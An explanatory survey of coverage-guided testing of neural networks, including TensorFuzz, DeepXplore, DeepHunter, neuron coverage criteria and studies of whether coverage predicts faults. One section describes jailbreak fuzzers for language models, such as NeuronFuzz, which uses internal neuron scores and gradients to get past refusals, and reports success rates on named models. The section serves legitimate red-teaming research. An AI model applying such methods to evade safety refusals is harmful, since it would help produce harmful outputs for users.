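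A differential oracle runs the same input on two systems that should agree, as Cadar and colleagues did with the core utilities and BusyBox. For networks, the second system can be a compressed copy of the first or another network trained for the same task. DeepXplore compares several networks this way. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) argues that needing several networks keeps an approach from scaling to state-of-the-art ones. Networks trained on similar data may also make the same mistake, and the oracle then misses it.

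### What counts as new in a network

An ordinary fuzzer such as AFL can run on the software that executes a network, but the branches it records are of little use. Odena and Goodfellow explain that most branches in this software depend on the size of the network's matrices rather than on the input values. Two images with different labels often trigger the same branches.

Recording the neurons' outputs leads to the opposite problem. In the six-neuron toy network, changing the input from (0, 1) to (0, 1.01) changes the output of neuron 4 from 3 to 3.03. The activation pattern stays the same, but the list of outputs is new. A fuzzer that treated every new list as new coverage would keep almost every input, so the inputs it kept would no longer guide its search. Activation patterns are coarser, but a large network has so many neurons near their switching points that a small change to an image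 can easily produce a new pattern too.

Odena and Goodfellow's tool, TensorFuzz, keeps an input only if the straight-line distance between its list of outputs and every list already in the collection exceeds a threshold that the tester sets. In the toy network, the outputs for (0, 1) and (0, 1.01) are 0.09 apart, while those for (0, 1) and (0, −1) are 12.6 apart. With a threshold of 1, TensorFuzz would discard (0, 1.01) and keep (0, −1). In practice, TensorFuzz often gives good results when it tracks only the last layer or the one before it.

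The threshold keeps near copies out of the collection, but it is unrelated to failure. In a program, a new branch at least leads to code that no earlier test has run. Two ordinary images that the network classifies correctly may produce very different lists of outputs, and a misclassified image may produce outputs very close to those of a correctly classified one. Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing of networks and describe the field's underlying assumption as a link between greater coverage and more errors.

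### Results of TensorFuzz and DeepHunter

Odena and Goodfellow first looked for numerical errors. They trained a network to read handwritten digits and deliberately gave it a badly written formula that could produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. The network was 98% accurate, and no image in the dataset triggered the error. TensorFuzz found a triggering image in each of its ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

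The second experiment in TensorFuzz compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. Developers often compress networks this way to save memory. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then mutated some of these images, keeping each pixel within 0.4 of its original value, and found disagreements for 70% of the images it tried. With the same number of mutations, random search found none.

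A third experiment used a small language model trained on Shakespeare. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz made the model produce six of ten forbidden words, while random search made it produce only one. Both methods got it to repeat words.

These comparisons show that TensorFuzz beats random search, but they don't show that its distance rule is the reason. A fuzzer builds on its earlier mutations, so it can move far from its starting image in many small steps. Odena and Goodfellow give few details of their random search. If it changed each image only once, it stayed much closer to the start, and some of TensorFuzz's advantage may come from taking more steps. A fairer control would keep as many mutated images as TensorFuzz does but choose which ones to keep at random.

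In the version of the paper published a year later, Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2019) also used the tool to find broken loss functions in popular code repositories. A loss function calculates the error that training is meant to reduce. The broken loss functions and the undefined number in the first experiment are both programming mistakes in the code around a network. Fuzzing carries over most easily to failures like these because they are almost as easy to recognize as a crash.

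DeepHunter can use any of five coverage criteria and four ways of choosing the next input to mutate. TensorFuzz tends to choose the inputs it added most recently. Xie and colleagues found that keeping the choice diverse, by favouring inputs the tool has seldom mutated, generally matters more than favouring recent ones. DeepHunter achieved higher coverage than TensorFuzz and DeepTest, and found more defects and more kinds of defect. When it counted neurons' unusually high or low values as new coverage, it found four times as many defects as TensorFuzz in a compressed version of MobileNet, an image classifier for phones.

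DeepHunter and TensorFuzz differ in their mutations, choice of inputs and definition of coverage, so an overall comparison cannot show how much the coverage criterion contributed. The effect of input choice is also still uncertain. *FuzzInsight* (2026), which studies this choice, notes that researchers have rarely measured its effect because they typically used random subsets of the available seeds.

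### Gradients as a sense of direction

Coverage helps a fuzzer test programs partly because programs give it little other guidance. If a program checks whether the first character is b, it takes the same branch for c as for z. The fuzzer gets a signal of progress only when it tries b.

A network provides much more information. Its scores change gradually, so a tester can see whether a mutation has brought a wrong label closer to first place, even if the label has not changed. The gradient also shows which changes would help most. Where neuron 4 of the toy network computes 7x₁ + 3x₂, raising x₁ has more than twice the effect of raising x₂ by the same amount. For an image of 784 pixels, a fuzzer would need a separate run to find the effect of changing each pixel, while one gradient calculation gives all 784 effects and takes only as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

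Odena and Goodfellow considered this objection and answered that gradient search needs a quantity to optimize. There is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to "not a number", so coverage was a reasonable guide in their first experiment, where they looked for inputs that produce that value. Their second experiment, where they looked for images on which two nearly identical networks disagree, is less convincing. Such networks are most likely to disagree when an image's two highest scores are almost equal, and gradient search can find such images directly, but Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz only with random search.

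*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* describes one of the tools that try to maximize both neuron coverage and the number of errors in a single optimization. If such a tool finds many errors, its results alone do not show whether coverage helped.

Coverage could still help find different kinds of failure. A gradient search tends to stop at the nearest wrong answer, and repeated searches may keep finding the same weakness. Coverage would help with this only if new coverage corresponded to new kinds of failure.

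### Fuzzing language models by their responses

Most fuzzers for language models look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They start from known jailbreaks, rewrite them, and send each new version to the model. A classifier or a second language model judges each response, and the fuzzer continues with the versions that worked. These tools therefore use the model's responses as feedback instead of branch or neuron coverage.

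Generating the responses is slow. In *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) tested LLM-Fuzzer, an existing tool of this kind, on five models. It needed between 180 and 304 responses for each jailbreak it found. Their timings work out to about two responses a second, compared with more than 1,000 runs a second for Böhme and Falk's programs. If the number of responses needed to find each new failure of a language model also grows exponentially, a tester will run out of money much sooner.

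Refusals also carry little information. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, none of the 64 starting prompts worked for any of 100 harmful questions. A fuzzer that records only success or failure can't rank these prompts by how close they came to working.

NeuronFuzz guides its search with a score from inside the model instead of the model's response. Xu and colleagues identified neurons whose outputs reliably differ between harmful and harmless requests, then trained a small classifier to combine them into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the neurons respond as they usually do to harmful requests. The score is available once the model has processed the prompt, before it writes anything. The fuzzer favours prompts with lower scores, uses gradients to decide where to change them, and has the model generate a response only to check the final result.

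The score predicts success on the three models that had enough successful jailbreaks to analyze. Xu and colleagues divided 4,000 prompts into ten groups by score, and groups with lower scores tended to have higher success rates, with rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.98.

They then compared NeuronFuzz with LLM-Fuzzer and three other automated methods: GCG, which uses gradients; AutoDAN, which uses genetic search; and PAIR, which uses another language model to revise the prompt. The table gives the share of the 100 questions for which each method found a working jailbreak.

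| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | LLM-Fuzzer | NeuronFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 19% | 47% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 86% | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 28% | 21% | 37% | 49% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 19% | 43% | 48% | 96% |

On the first three models, NeuronFuzz beat the best alternative by at most six percentage points. On the two that resisted the starting prompts best, it won by 27 and 48 points. A successful search took about a minute on average, roughly half as long as with LLM-Fuzzer, but on most models it was no faster than PAIR. Some jailbreaks also worked on models whose neurons the tool had never examined. Xu and colleagues took the best prompt from a search on two open models and tried it on six models they could reach only through an online service, where it succeeded on 17% to 85%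 of questions, depending on the model.

### A gain without coverage

Xu and colleagues describe NeuronFuzz as inspired by coverage-guided fuzzing, but it rewards a prompt only for lowering the score, not for producing a new combination of neuron outputs. The gain therefore cannot come from coverage.

Their further tests show what does matter. When they built the score from randomly chosen neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate fell from 100% to 16%. Access to the inside of the model was of little use without neurons connected to the failure. On GPT-OSS-20B, they removed other parts of the method and allowed 100 rounds of search instead of 20:

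| Feedback | Where the prompt changes | Questions with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Where the gradient points | 99% |
| Score | At random | 21% |
| Success or failure only | At random | 4% |

The score alone raised the rate from 4% to 21%, and the gradient accounted for the rest of the increase. LLM-Fuzzer, however, reached 48% on the same model using only success or failure as feedback. The two tools had different search budgets, but their mutations probably matter too. LLM-Fuzzer rephrases, shortens and expands prompts, while NeuronFuzz replaces a few words at a time, and such small changes seldom help without guidance on where to make them.

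Xu and colleagues did not test a version that rewards new neuron outputs, so their results do not rule out a small benefit from coverage. But a score tied to the failure, together with the score's gradient, is enough to explain the improvement.

Such a score requires examples of the failure in advance. Xu and colleagues started from 7,000 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, which they could collect because people already know what a harmful request looks like. An auditor looking for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet would have no examples to train on. Coverage can be measured without such examples, which is the main reason left for auditors to use it.

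## What do coverage criteria measure, in code and in networks?

A coverage criterion lists the things a test suite should exercise, such as the lines of a program or the neurons of a network, and coverage is the share of them that the suite does exercise. For programs, low coverage is a reliable warning, because tests cannot find a bug in code they never run, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are good. Since 2017, researchers have proposed more than a dozen criteria for neural networks. A few inputs are enough to satisfy some of these, while others have more targets than any tool can track.

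### Statements, branches and MC/DC

Suppose the post office requires a signature for any insured parcel that is heavy or going abroad:

```
signature = False
if (heavy or abroad) and insured:
    signature = True
```

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run in at least one test. One test with a heavy, insured parcel going abroad runs all three lines, so it achieves 100% statement coverage. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the condition is false, so the tester might add a second test with the same parcel uninsured.

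Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. For each of the three conditions, the suite must show that changing that condition alone can change the result. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Heavy | Abroad | Insured | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in weight, tests 2 and 3 only in destination, and tests 3 and 4 only in insurance. The result also changes within each pair. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) explains MC/DC with a condition of the same form.

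MC/DC can expose mistakes that branch coverage misses. If the programmer typed `and` instead of `or`, the program would still pass the two tests for branch coverage. MC/DC for the mistaken condition requires a test with a heavy, insured parcel that stays in the country, and the program would fail it by not requiring a signature.

MC/DC also avoids an explosion within a single decision. With 30 independent conditions, 31 tests can be enough, although there are more than a billion combinations. The aviation standard DO-178C requires MC/DC for the most critical software. But the criterion applies to each decision separately. The postage program has three separate if-statements. A light domestic parcel sent by ordinary delivery and a heavy foreign one sent by express together cover every branch, but only two of the eight paths.

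None of these criteria checks whether the output is correct. A test suite that runs every statement without checking the results has 100% statement coverage. The criteria also leave out code that nobody wrote, such as the missing check for parcels above 30 kilograms.

### How well coverage predicts the bugs a suite finds

Researchers often measure the quality of a test suite with mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, and puts a small error in each, such as changing > to ≥. The suite's mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

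In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) compared coverage with mutation scores for 31,000 test suites of five large Java programs. Before accounting for suite size, they found a moderate to high correlation. But larger suites tend to have higher coverage and find more errors, so size alone might explain the link. When they compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation typically dropped to low to moderate. They call a correlation low if it is below 0.4 and moderate if it is 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

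Some of the remaining correlation is automatic, because a suite can't detect a mutant without running the changed code. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore also calculated a normalized score that counts only the mutants in code the suite runs. For suites of equal size, coverage correlated only weakly with this score. Coverage measures how much of a program the tests run, but it is a poor guide to how well they check the code they run. Stricter criteria added little, since the types of coverage correlated with each other at above 0.9.

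The software research blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2021) concluded in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* that the number of tests has most of the predictive value. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) dispute the reasoning behind this in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They argue that suite size is not a confounding variable (an outside factor that distorts the relationship between coverage and the errors found).

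Comparing only test suites of the same size can mislead. Suppose a program has ten functions of equal length with one bug each, and every test runs a different function and finds its bug. Three tests give 30% coverage and find three bugs, and seven tests give 70% and find seven. Coverage and the number of tests both predict the number of bugs found perfectly, so a researcher couldn't tell from these data which of the two matters. But all suites of five tests have the same coverage and find the same number of bugs, so a researcher who compared only those would have no correlation to measure.

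Chen and colleagues instead analyse size and coverage together, with size as a covariate. They also propose a measure called probabilistic coupling, which estimates how well a set of test goals represents a given bug. If a bug causes a failure every time a certain line runs, any test that covers the line will find it. If only one in 100 inputs that reach the line triggers the bug, a suite that covers the line can easily miss it. Their objection changes how researchers should measure the relationship, but it doesn't make full coverage strong evidence that a program works.

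Other studies have found stronger links. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites an analysis of the development history of two large systems, in which coverage correlated moderately with effectiveness for one and strongly for the other. What the tests check also matters. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites a study of Java programs in which effectiveness correlated strongly with the number of assertions, the statements in a test that check whether the program behaves as it should.

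Language models now write many software tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines about 101,000 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs. The number of tests in a suite was barely related to its quality. Among suites written by the same model, coverage hardly predicted how many bugs the tests found, with correlations typically below 0.2. Coverage was more useful for comparing models, since models with higher average branch coverage also had higher average mutation scores. That correlation was 0.82, or 0.78 when every suite had ten tests.

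That result applies to tests written from the corrected code. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models the version with the bug, coverage no longer reliably indicated whether the tests would find it. A model that works out the expected output from faulty code can treat the bug as intended behaviour and write a test that runs the faulty line and passes.

### DeepXplore and neuron coverage

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input was enough to run 100% of the code for most of the networks they tested. They proposed counting neurons instead:

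neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test) / (all neurons)

Their tool, DeepXplore, needs at least two networks trained for the same task. It looks for inputs on which they disagree, while also trying to activate new neurons:

1. Start. The tool takes an input that all the networks put in the same class, c.
2. Choose. It picks one network at random to disagree with the others, and a neuron that no test has activated yet.
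3. Change the input. It follows the gradient to increase (the other networks' scores for c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's score for c) + λ₂ × (the neuron's output). The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each goal.
4. Keep it realistic. The tool allows only certain changes, such as making the whole photograph brighter or darker.
5. Stop. Once the networks disagree, the tool saves the input and records which neurons it activated.

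The disagreement is a differential oracle, so nobody has to label the new inputs. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malicious software. For each network, DeepXplore started from 2,000 inputs and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. One driving network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road, but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

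Pei and colleagues tested what neuron coverage contributed by running the tool on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term, three times each. Adding the term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. The total pixel change between the original and new images was 7% to 30% larger. Pei and colleagues interpret this as greater diversity, but an image can differ more from the original and still show the same weakness.

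They had better evidence that the neurons an image activates are related to its content. In a digit network with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, while images of two different digits shared about 46. A test suite with images of only one digit would therefore probably miss neurons that other digits activate.

One of their own examples shows a limit of neuron coverage. They imagine a network that distinguishes faces from cars and has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The network might mistake a clown for a car, and random tests are unlikely to find this mistake because they rarely activate both neurons together. Neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so a photograph of a red car and one of an ordinary face would cover both neurons without testing the combination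 that causes the mistake.

### Four neurons and three tests

Later criteria differ in what they count. The following example has one layer of four neurons, whose outputs in three tests are:

| Test | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0, neuron coverage is 3/4, because only neuron C stays inactive. With a threshold of 0.5, neuron D no longer counts as active, so coverage falls to 2/4. The tester chooses this threshold, which line coverage doesn't need because a line of code either runs or doesn't.

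Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, wanted to know how much of each neuron's usual range the tests reach. They record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data and divide this range into k equal sections:

k-multisection coverage = (sections that at least one test reaches) / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose all four neurons ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and k is 4. Neuron A reaches the first and fourth sections, B reaches the first and third, C reaches only the first, and D reaches the first and second. The tests therefore cover 7 of the 16 sections. Test 3 doesn't increase neuron coverage at either threshold, but it adds a section here because it raises neuron D above 0.25 for the first time.

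The same paper also considers outputs outside the training range, which it treats as unusual behaviour. Boundary coverage counts two targets for each neuron:

boundary coverage = (neurons that go above their range + neurons that go below it) / (2 × number of neurons)

In the example, the result is 0/8. If neuron A had never exceeded 0.85 in training, test 1 would cover one target and raise the result to 1/8. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only values above the training maximum. Ma and colleagues found that ordinary test data mostly stay within the training range.

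Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer in at least one test. With k = 1, coverage is 2/4, because neuron A is the most active in tests 1 and 3 and neuron B in test 2. With k = 2, coverage rises to 3/4, because neuron D is among the two most active in all three tests.

### Pairs, combinations and paths

The clown example requires criteria that consider several neurons at once. Combinatorial coverage takes every group of t neurons in a layer and counts the on-off combinations that the tests produce. With t = 2, the four neurons form six pairs with four possible combinations each, and the three tests cover 11 of these 24 targets. With t = 4, the criterion counts activation patterns of the whole layer. The tests produce only two of the 16 possible patterns, because tests 1 and 3 turn on the same neurons.

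Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neurons in neighbouring layers by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed into it as its conditions. Two tests satisfy sign-sign coverage for a condition neuron and a decision neuron if both neurons switch on or off between the tests and no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer does.

In the six-neuron toy network, the inputs (1, −0.1) and (0, −1) do this for neurons 1 and 4:

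| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.1) | 3.9, on | 0.2, on | −1.1, off | 6.4, on |
| (0, −1) | −1, off | 2, on | −1, off | −14, off |

Neuron 1 is the only neuron in the first layer that switches, and neuron 4 switches as well. But neuron 1 may not be the only cause. Neuron 2 stays on while its output rises from 0.2 to 2, and neuron 4 multiplies that output by −7. This change alone would have turned neuron 4 off. In the parcel example, two tests can hold the other conditions exactly constant because each is either true or false, whereas a neuron's output can change a great deal while the neuron stays on.

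Sun and colleagues partly address this with three further criteria that also consider the size of a change. Value-sign coverage, for example, requires a neuron in the next layer to switch while none in the current layer does. The tester has to decide how large a change must be to count.

Path-based criteria look at neurons across several layers. One version takes a neuron from each of k consecutive layers and counts the on-off combinations along every such path. Neuron path coverage instead builds its paths from estimates of which neurons contributed most to the network's decision. This is closer to a program's control flow because it is meant to leave out neurons that made little difference, but errors in the estimates can put the wrong neurons on a path.

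### Surprise, covariance and cause

Some criteria measure how varied or unusual the network's responses are. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, review several of them. Surprise adequacy compares the neuron outputs for a test input with those for the training data. One version works like this:

surprise = (distance to the nearest training example with the same label) / (distance from that example to the nearest one with another label)

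Suppose test 1 was a training image of a 3, test 2 was a training image of an 8, and test 3 is a new image that the network labels as a 3. The neurons' outputs for tests 3 and 1 are 0.14 apart, and those for tests 1 and 2 are 1.14 apart. The surprise is the first distance divided by the second, about 0.12, so judging by these outputs, the new image is a fairly ordinary 3. Surprise coverage divides a range of surprise values into sections and counts how many the tests reach, but meaningless noise can also have a high surprise value.

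Neural coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids thresholds and sections altogether. It uses the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise and fall together across the tests and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its output is spread. For a layer of m neurons,

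NLC = (sum of the absolute values of all m × m covariances) / m²

and the result for the network is the sum over its layers. After tests 1 and 2, the four-neuron layer has an NLC of 0.045. Adding test 3 lowers it to 0.040, because that test resembles test 1 and makes the outputs less spread out on average. A percentage of covered targets could never fall when a tester adds a test. NLC also has no maximum, so it cannot show when testing is complete.

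Causal coverage starts from the connections between neurons in neighbouring layers. It uses statistics to check which of these connections a tester could detect from the neuron outputs in the test suite alone:

causal coverage = (connections that the tests reveal) / (all connections considered)

Neuron C is off in all three tests, so they can't show whether it affects the next layer. To detect one neuron's effect on another, tests have to vary the first neuron's output enough to distinguish its effect from the influence of other neurons.

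### Which criteria explode

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, compared how much computation and memory the main criteria need. They classify combinatorial and path coverage as exponential, because each additional neuron in a group or path doubles the number of on-off combinations. The other criteria they analysed grow more slowly, although some still need a lot of computation. The following table shows the number of targets for a network with six layers of 50 ReLU neurons:

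| Criterion | Targets |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 300 |
| Boundary coverage | 600 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 12,500 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 300,000 |
| Groups of 3 neurons in a layer | 940,800 |
| Groups of 10 neurons in a layer | about 6 × 10¹³ |
| Paths through 3 layers | 4 million |
| Paths through 6 layers | 10¹² |
| Complete activation patterns | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

A single test covers many targets, so a tester needs far fewer tests than targets. For groups of ten neurons, each test produces one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations in every group, so full coverage takes at least 1,024 tests. That number is manageable, but a tool would have to track 60 trillion targets. Covering every complete pattern of just one layer of 50 neurons would take at least 2⁵⁰ tests, or about 10¹⁵.

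NLC and surprise adequacy are not in the table because they have no fixed list of targets. NLC stores a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer, so doubling a layer's width quadruples the memory. Surprise adequacy requires comparing each new input with the training data, which can take a long time with millions of examples.

Sun and colleagues note that a coverage criterion can be so weak that a few inputs satisfy it and testing stops too early, or so strong that nobody can satisfy it with a reasonable amount of computation.

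Neuron coverage is often too weak a criterion. According to Sun and colleagues, a few training images can be enough to reach 100%. Starting from nine images, Pei and colleagues took less than eight seconds to activate every neuron they counted in each of three digit-recognition networks. They didn't count the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. Once coverage reaches 100%, no further test can raise the score, even if it exposes a new failure.

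In an extreme case, Berthier and colleagues tested a network that recognizes human activities from smartphone sensors, and one random input gave a neuron coverage of 99.4%. They attributed this to the tool reading the neurons' outputs after ReLU had replaced negative sums with zero, which made it treat every neuron in most layers as active. On their clothing network, where the tool could tell active from inactive neurons, one image covered 36.5%. The pixel-by-pixel search then added 92 images, and coverage rose to 56.9%. All 92 came from the same picture, so the suite still contained only one type of clothing.

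Neurons in language models have even more chances to become active. A neuron in a transformer produces a separate output for each token, and under the basic definition, one high output is enough for it to count as active, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives each neuron up to 1,000 chances in a single test.

Raising the threshold makes neuron coverage harder to satisfy. Pei and colleagues tested three large image classifiers with a threshold of 0.75, after rescaling each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1, and ten random images covered between 0.3% and 1.5% of the neurons. But there is no particular reason to choose 0.75, so a low score could mean that the tests are poor or that the threshold is too high. k-multisection coverage has a similar problem. An ordinary neuron has only one output per input, so full coverage takes at least k tests, and testers can make the criterion as demanding as they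 like by choosing a larger k.

Criteria based on several neurons can be too strong even when the number of targets does not grow exponentially. Berthier and colleagues ran ten rounds of concolic search for pairs of neurons on the clothing network, and sign-sign coverage reached only 0.003%. The first successful test added less than 0.001 percentage points, and at that rate full coverage would take more than 100,000 successful tests. Some targets may also be impossible to cover. A tester stuck at 40% may therefore be unable to tell whether the suite is missing something or has already covered everything that can happen.

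Testers can shorten the list by grouping neurons whose outputs vary together. Berthier and colleagues summarized each of three layers of the clothing network by three features, each a weighted combination of neuron outputs, and divided every feature into five ranges. That left 45 targets, and 100 images covered 39 of them. But the features captured less than 20% of the variation in neuron outputs in each of the first two layers, and 47% in the third. Tests could cover all 45 targets and still miss a failure that depended on the rest of the variation.

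## Does higher neuron coverage mean a better test?

A test suite with higher neuron coverage usually contains more varied inputs, but it does not reliably find more failures. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, and part of the disagreement comes from three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Coverage tracks diversity. A suite with more kinds of input gets a higher score.
- Coverage detects unusual inputs. An input that is unlike the others raises the score.
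- Coverage predicts undiscovered faults. If a network passes a high-coverage suite, fewer failures remain than if it had passed a low-coverage one.

The evidence supports the first claim for several criteria and the second for several others. The third claim has the least support, although it is the one an auditor would most like to rely on.

### Larger suites have higher coverage

Researchers who proposed new criteria often supported them with a simple experiment. They measured the coverage of ordinary test images, added the same number of adversarial examples, and found that coverage rose. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, point out that the second suite is also twice as large. They repeated the experiment on a network that classifies small colour photographs, but also tried adding ordinary images instead:

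| Test suite | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial examples | 63.83% |
| The same, plus 5,000 other ordinary images | 64.50% |

The ordinary images raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones, so a rise in coverage does not show that a criterion responds to errors.

Li and colleagues (2019) raised a different objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour into many small compartments, such as sections of each neuron's range. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these compartments, while ordinary images were sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial examples can therefore find them whether or not it aims for new compartments. In their view, earlier papers had credited coverage with failures that the adversarial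 search had found.

This short paper's experiments were preliminary, but its argument fits DeepXplore's results. DeepXplore found fewer disagreements with its coverage term than without it.

### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested what happens when a tool tries to raise coverage. They started from two standard gradient attacks. One of these looks for a change to an image that makes the following sum as small as possible:

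a × (how far the network is from a wrong answer) + (size of the change)

The constant a sets the balance between the two goals. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a third term to each attack:

λ × (unevenness of the neurons' outputs in a layer)

Making the outputs more even activates neurons that would otherwise stay below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, this raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% over its starting value.

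They varied λ from 0 to 100,000 and applied the attacks to eight networks that read digits, classified photographs or steered cars, producing 2,095 suites of 100 images each. They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with how many images the network got wrong, how natural the images looked according to two automatic scores, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. For each of these three qualities, they had 64 results, covering different networks, attacks, thresholds and scores.

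| Quality of the suite | Strong correlation in the hoped-for direction | Correlation in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balanced answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each handwritten digit and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the network labelled 45% of the altered images as an 8, compared with 10% of the originals. Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so making a 6 or a 1 look more like an 8 to the network is an easy way to raise coverage.

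Neuron coverage also rewards inputs that activate many neurons at once. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single photograph that contains both covers both neurons. A test suite can then cover these neurons without including a photograph of a vehicle without a stop sign, or of an empty road. The clown example had the opposite problem, because the tests missed a combination.

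The experiment's design partly explains the negative results for wrong answers. As λ rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. An attack that also has to even out the neurons' outputs is less able to find errors. The experiment therefore shows that pursuing coverage can make failures harder to find, but not that a suite that happens to have high coverage is worse than one with low coverage.

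The results also varied a lot between similar networks. With the same attack and a threshold of 0.2, the correlation between coverage and wrong answers was 0.76 for one digit network and −0.23 for a smaller one of the same type.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined images from DeepXplore and DeepTest, in case another way of raising coverage worked better. They found no strong correlation in the hoped-for direction for DeepXplore and only one for DeepTest, between coverage and balanced answers. Both tools had turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a test generator, though they do not call it useless.

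### Coverage against gradients

Instead of trying to raise coverage, a tester could follow the gradient towards errors. Shenao Yan and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. Gradient attacks were better than the coverage-driven method at finding failures, and retraining a network on the images they produced did more to make it robust. Higher coverage was also not consistently associated with a better retrained model.

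Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They added a larger network, higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests, and reached the same conclusion.

One finding was more favourable to the coverage-driven tools. Retraining a network on images from gradient attacks did not repair the failures those tools found. Yan and colleagues attributed this to the tools' ability to change images in ways that a gradient attack cannot. Yang and colleagues tested this by restricting the tools to changes that gradients can handle, and retraining still did not repair the failures. The two approaches therefore seem to find different failures, which is a reason to use both. But the tools differ from gradient attacks in their whole search procedure, so coverage may not be the reason they find different failures.

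### Suites of equal size

These studies used coverage to generate tests. Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied suite size for ordinary programs) asked whether coverage can be used to judge an existing suite. They built suites by mixing ordinary images and adversarial examples in random proportions. All suites in a comparison had the same number of inputs, either 100, 500 or 1,000. They created 500 suites for each setting and used nine combinations of network and dataset. If a criterion responds to adversarial examples, suites with a larger share of them should have higher coverage.

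The criteria that count neurons or sections of their ranges generally did not behave this way. Surprise coverage, which compares the neurons' outputs with those for the training data, did better. For more than half of the combinations, one version had at least a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial examples or errors.

The group later expanded the study into *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*. Each suite now had 800 inputs, up to 70% of them errors. The table gives rank correlations between coverage and the share of errors for one network that classifies photographs. The first attack, CW, changes images as little as possible. The second, FGSM, changes them in a single step and tends to move them further from the originals.

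| Criterion | Errors from CW | Errors from FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Boundary coverage | −0.34 | 0.80 |
| k-multisection coverage | −0.96 | −0.02 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood-based) | 0.95 | 0.94 |

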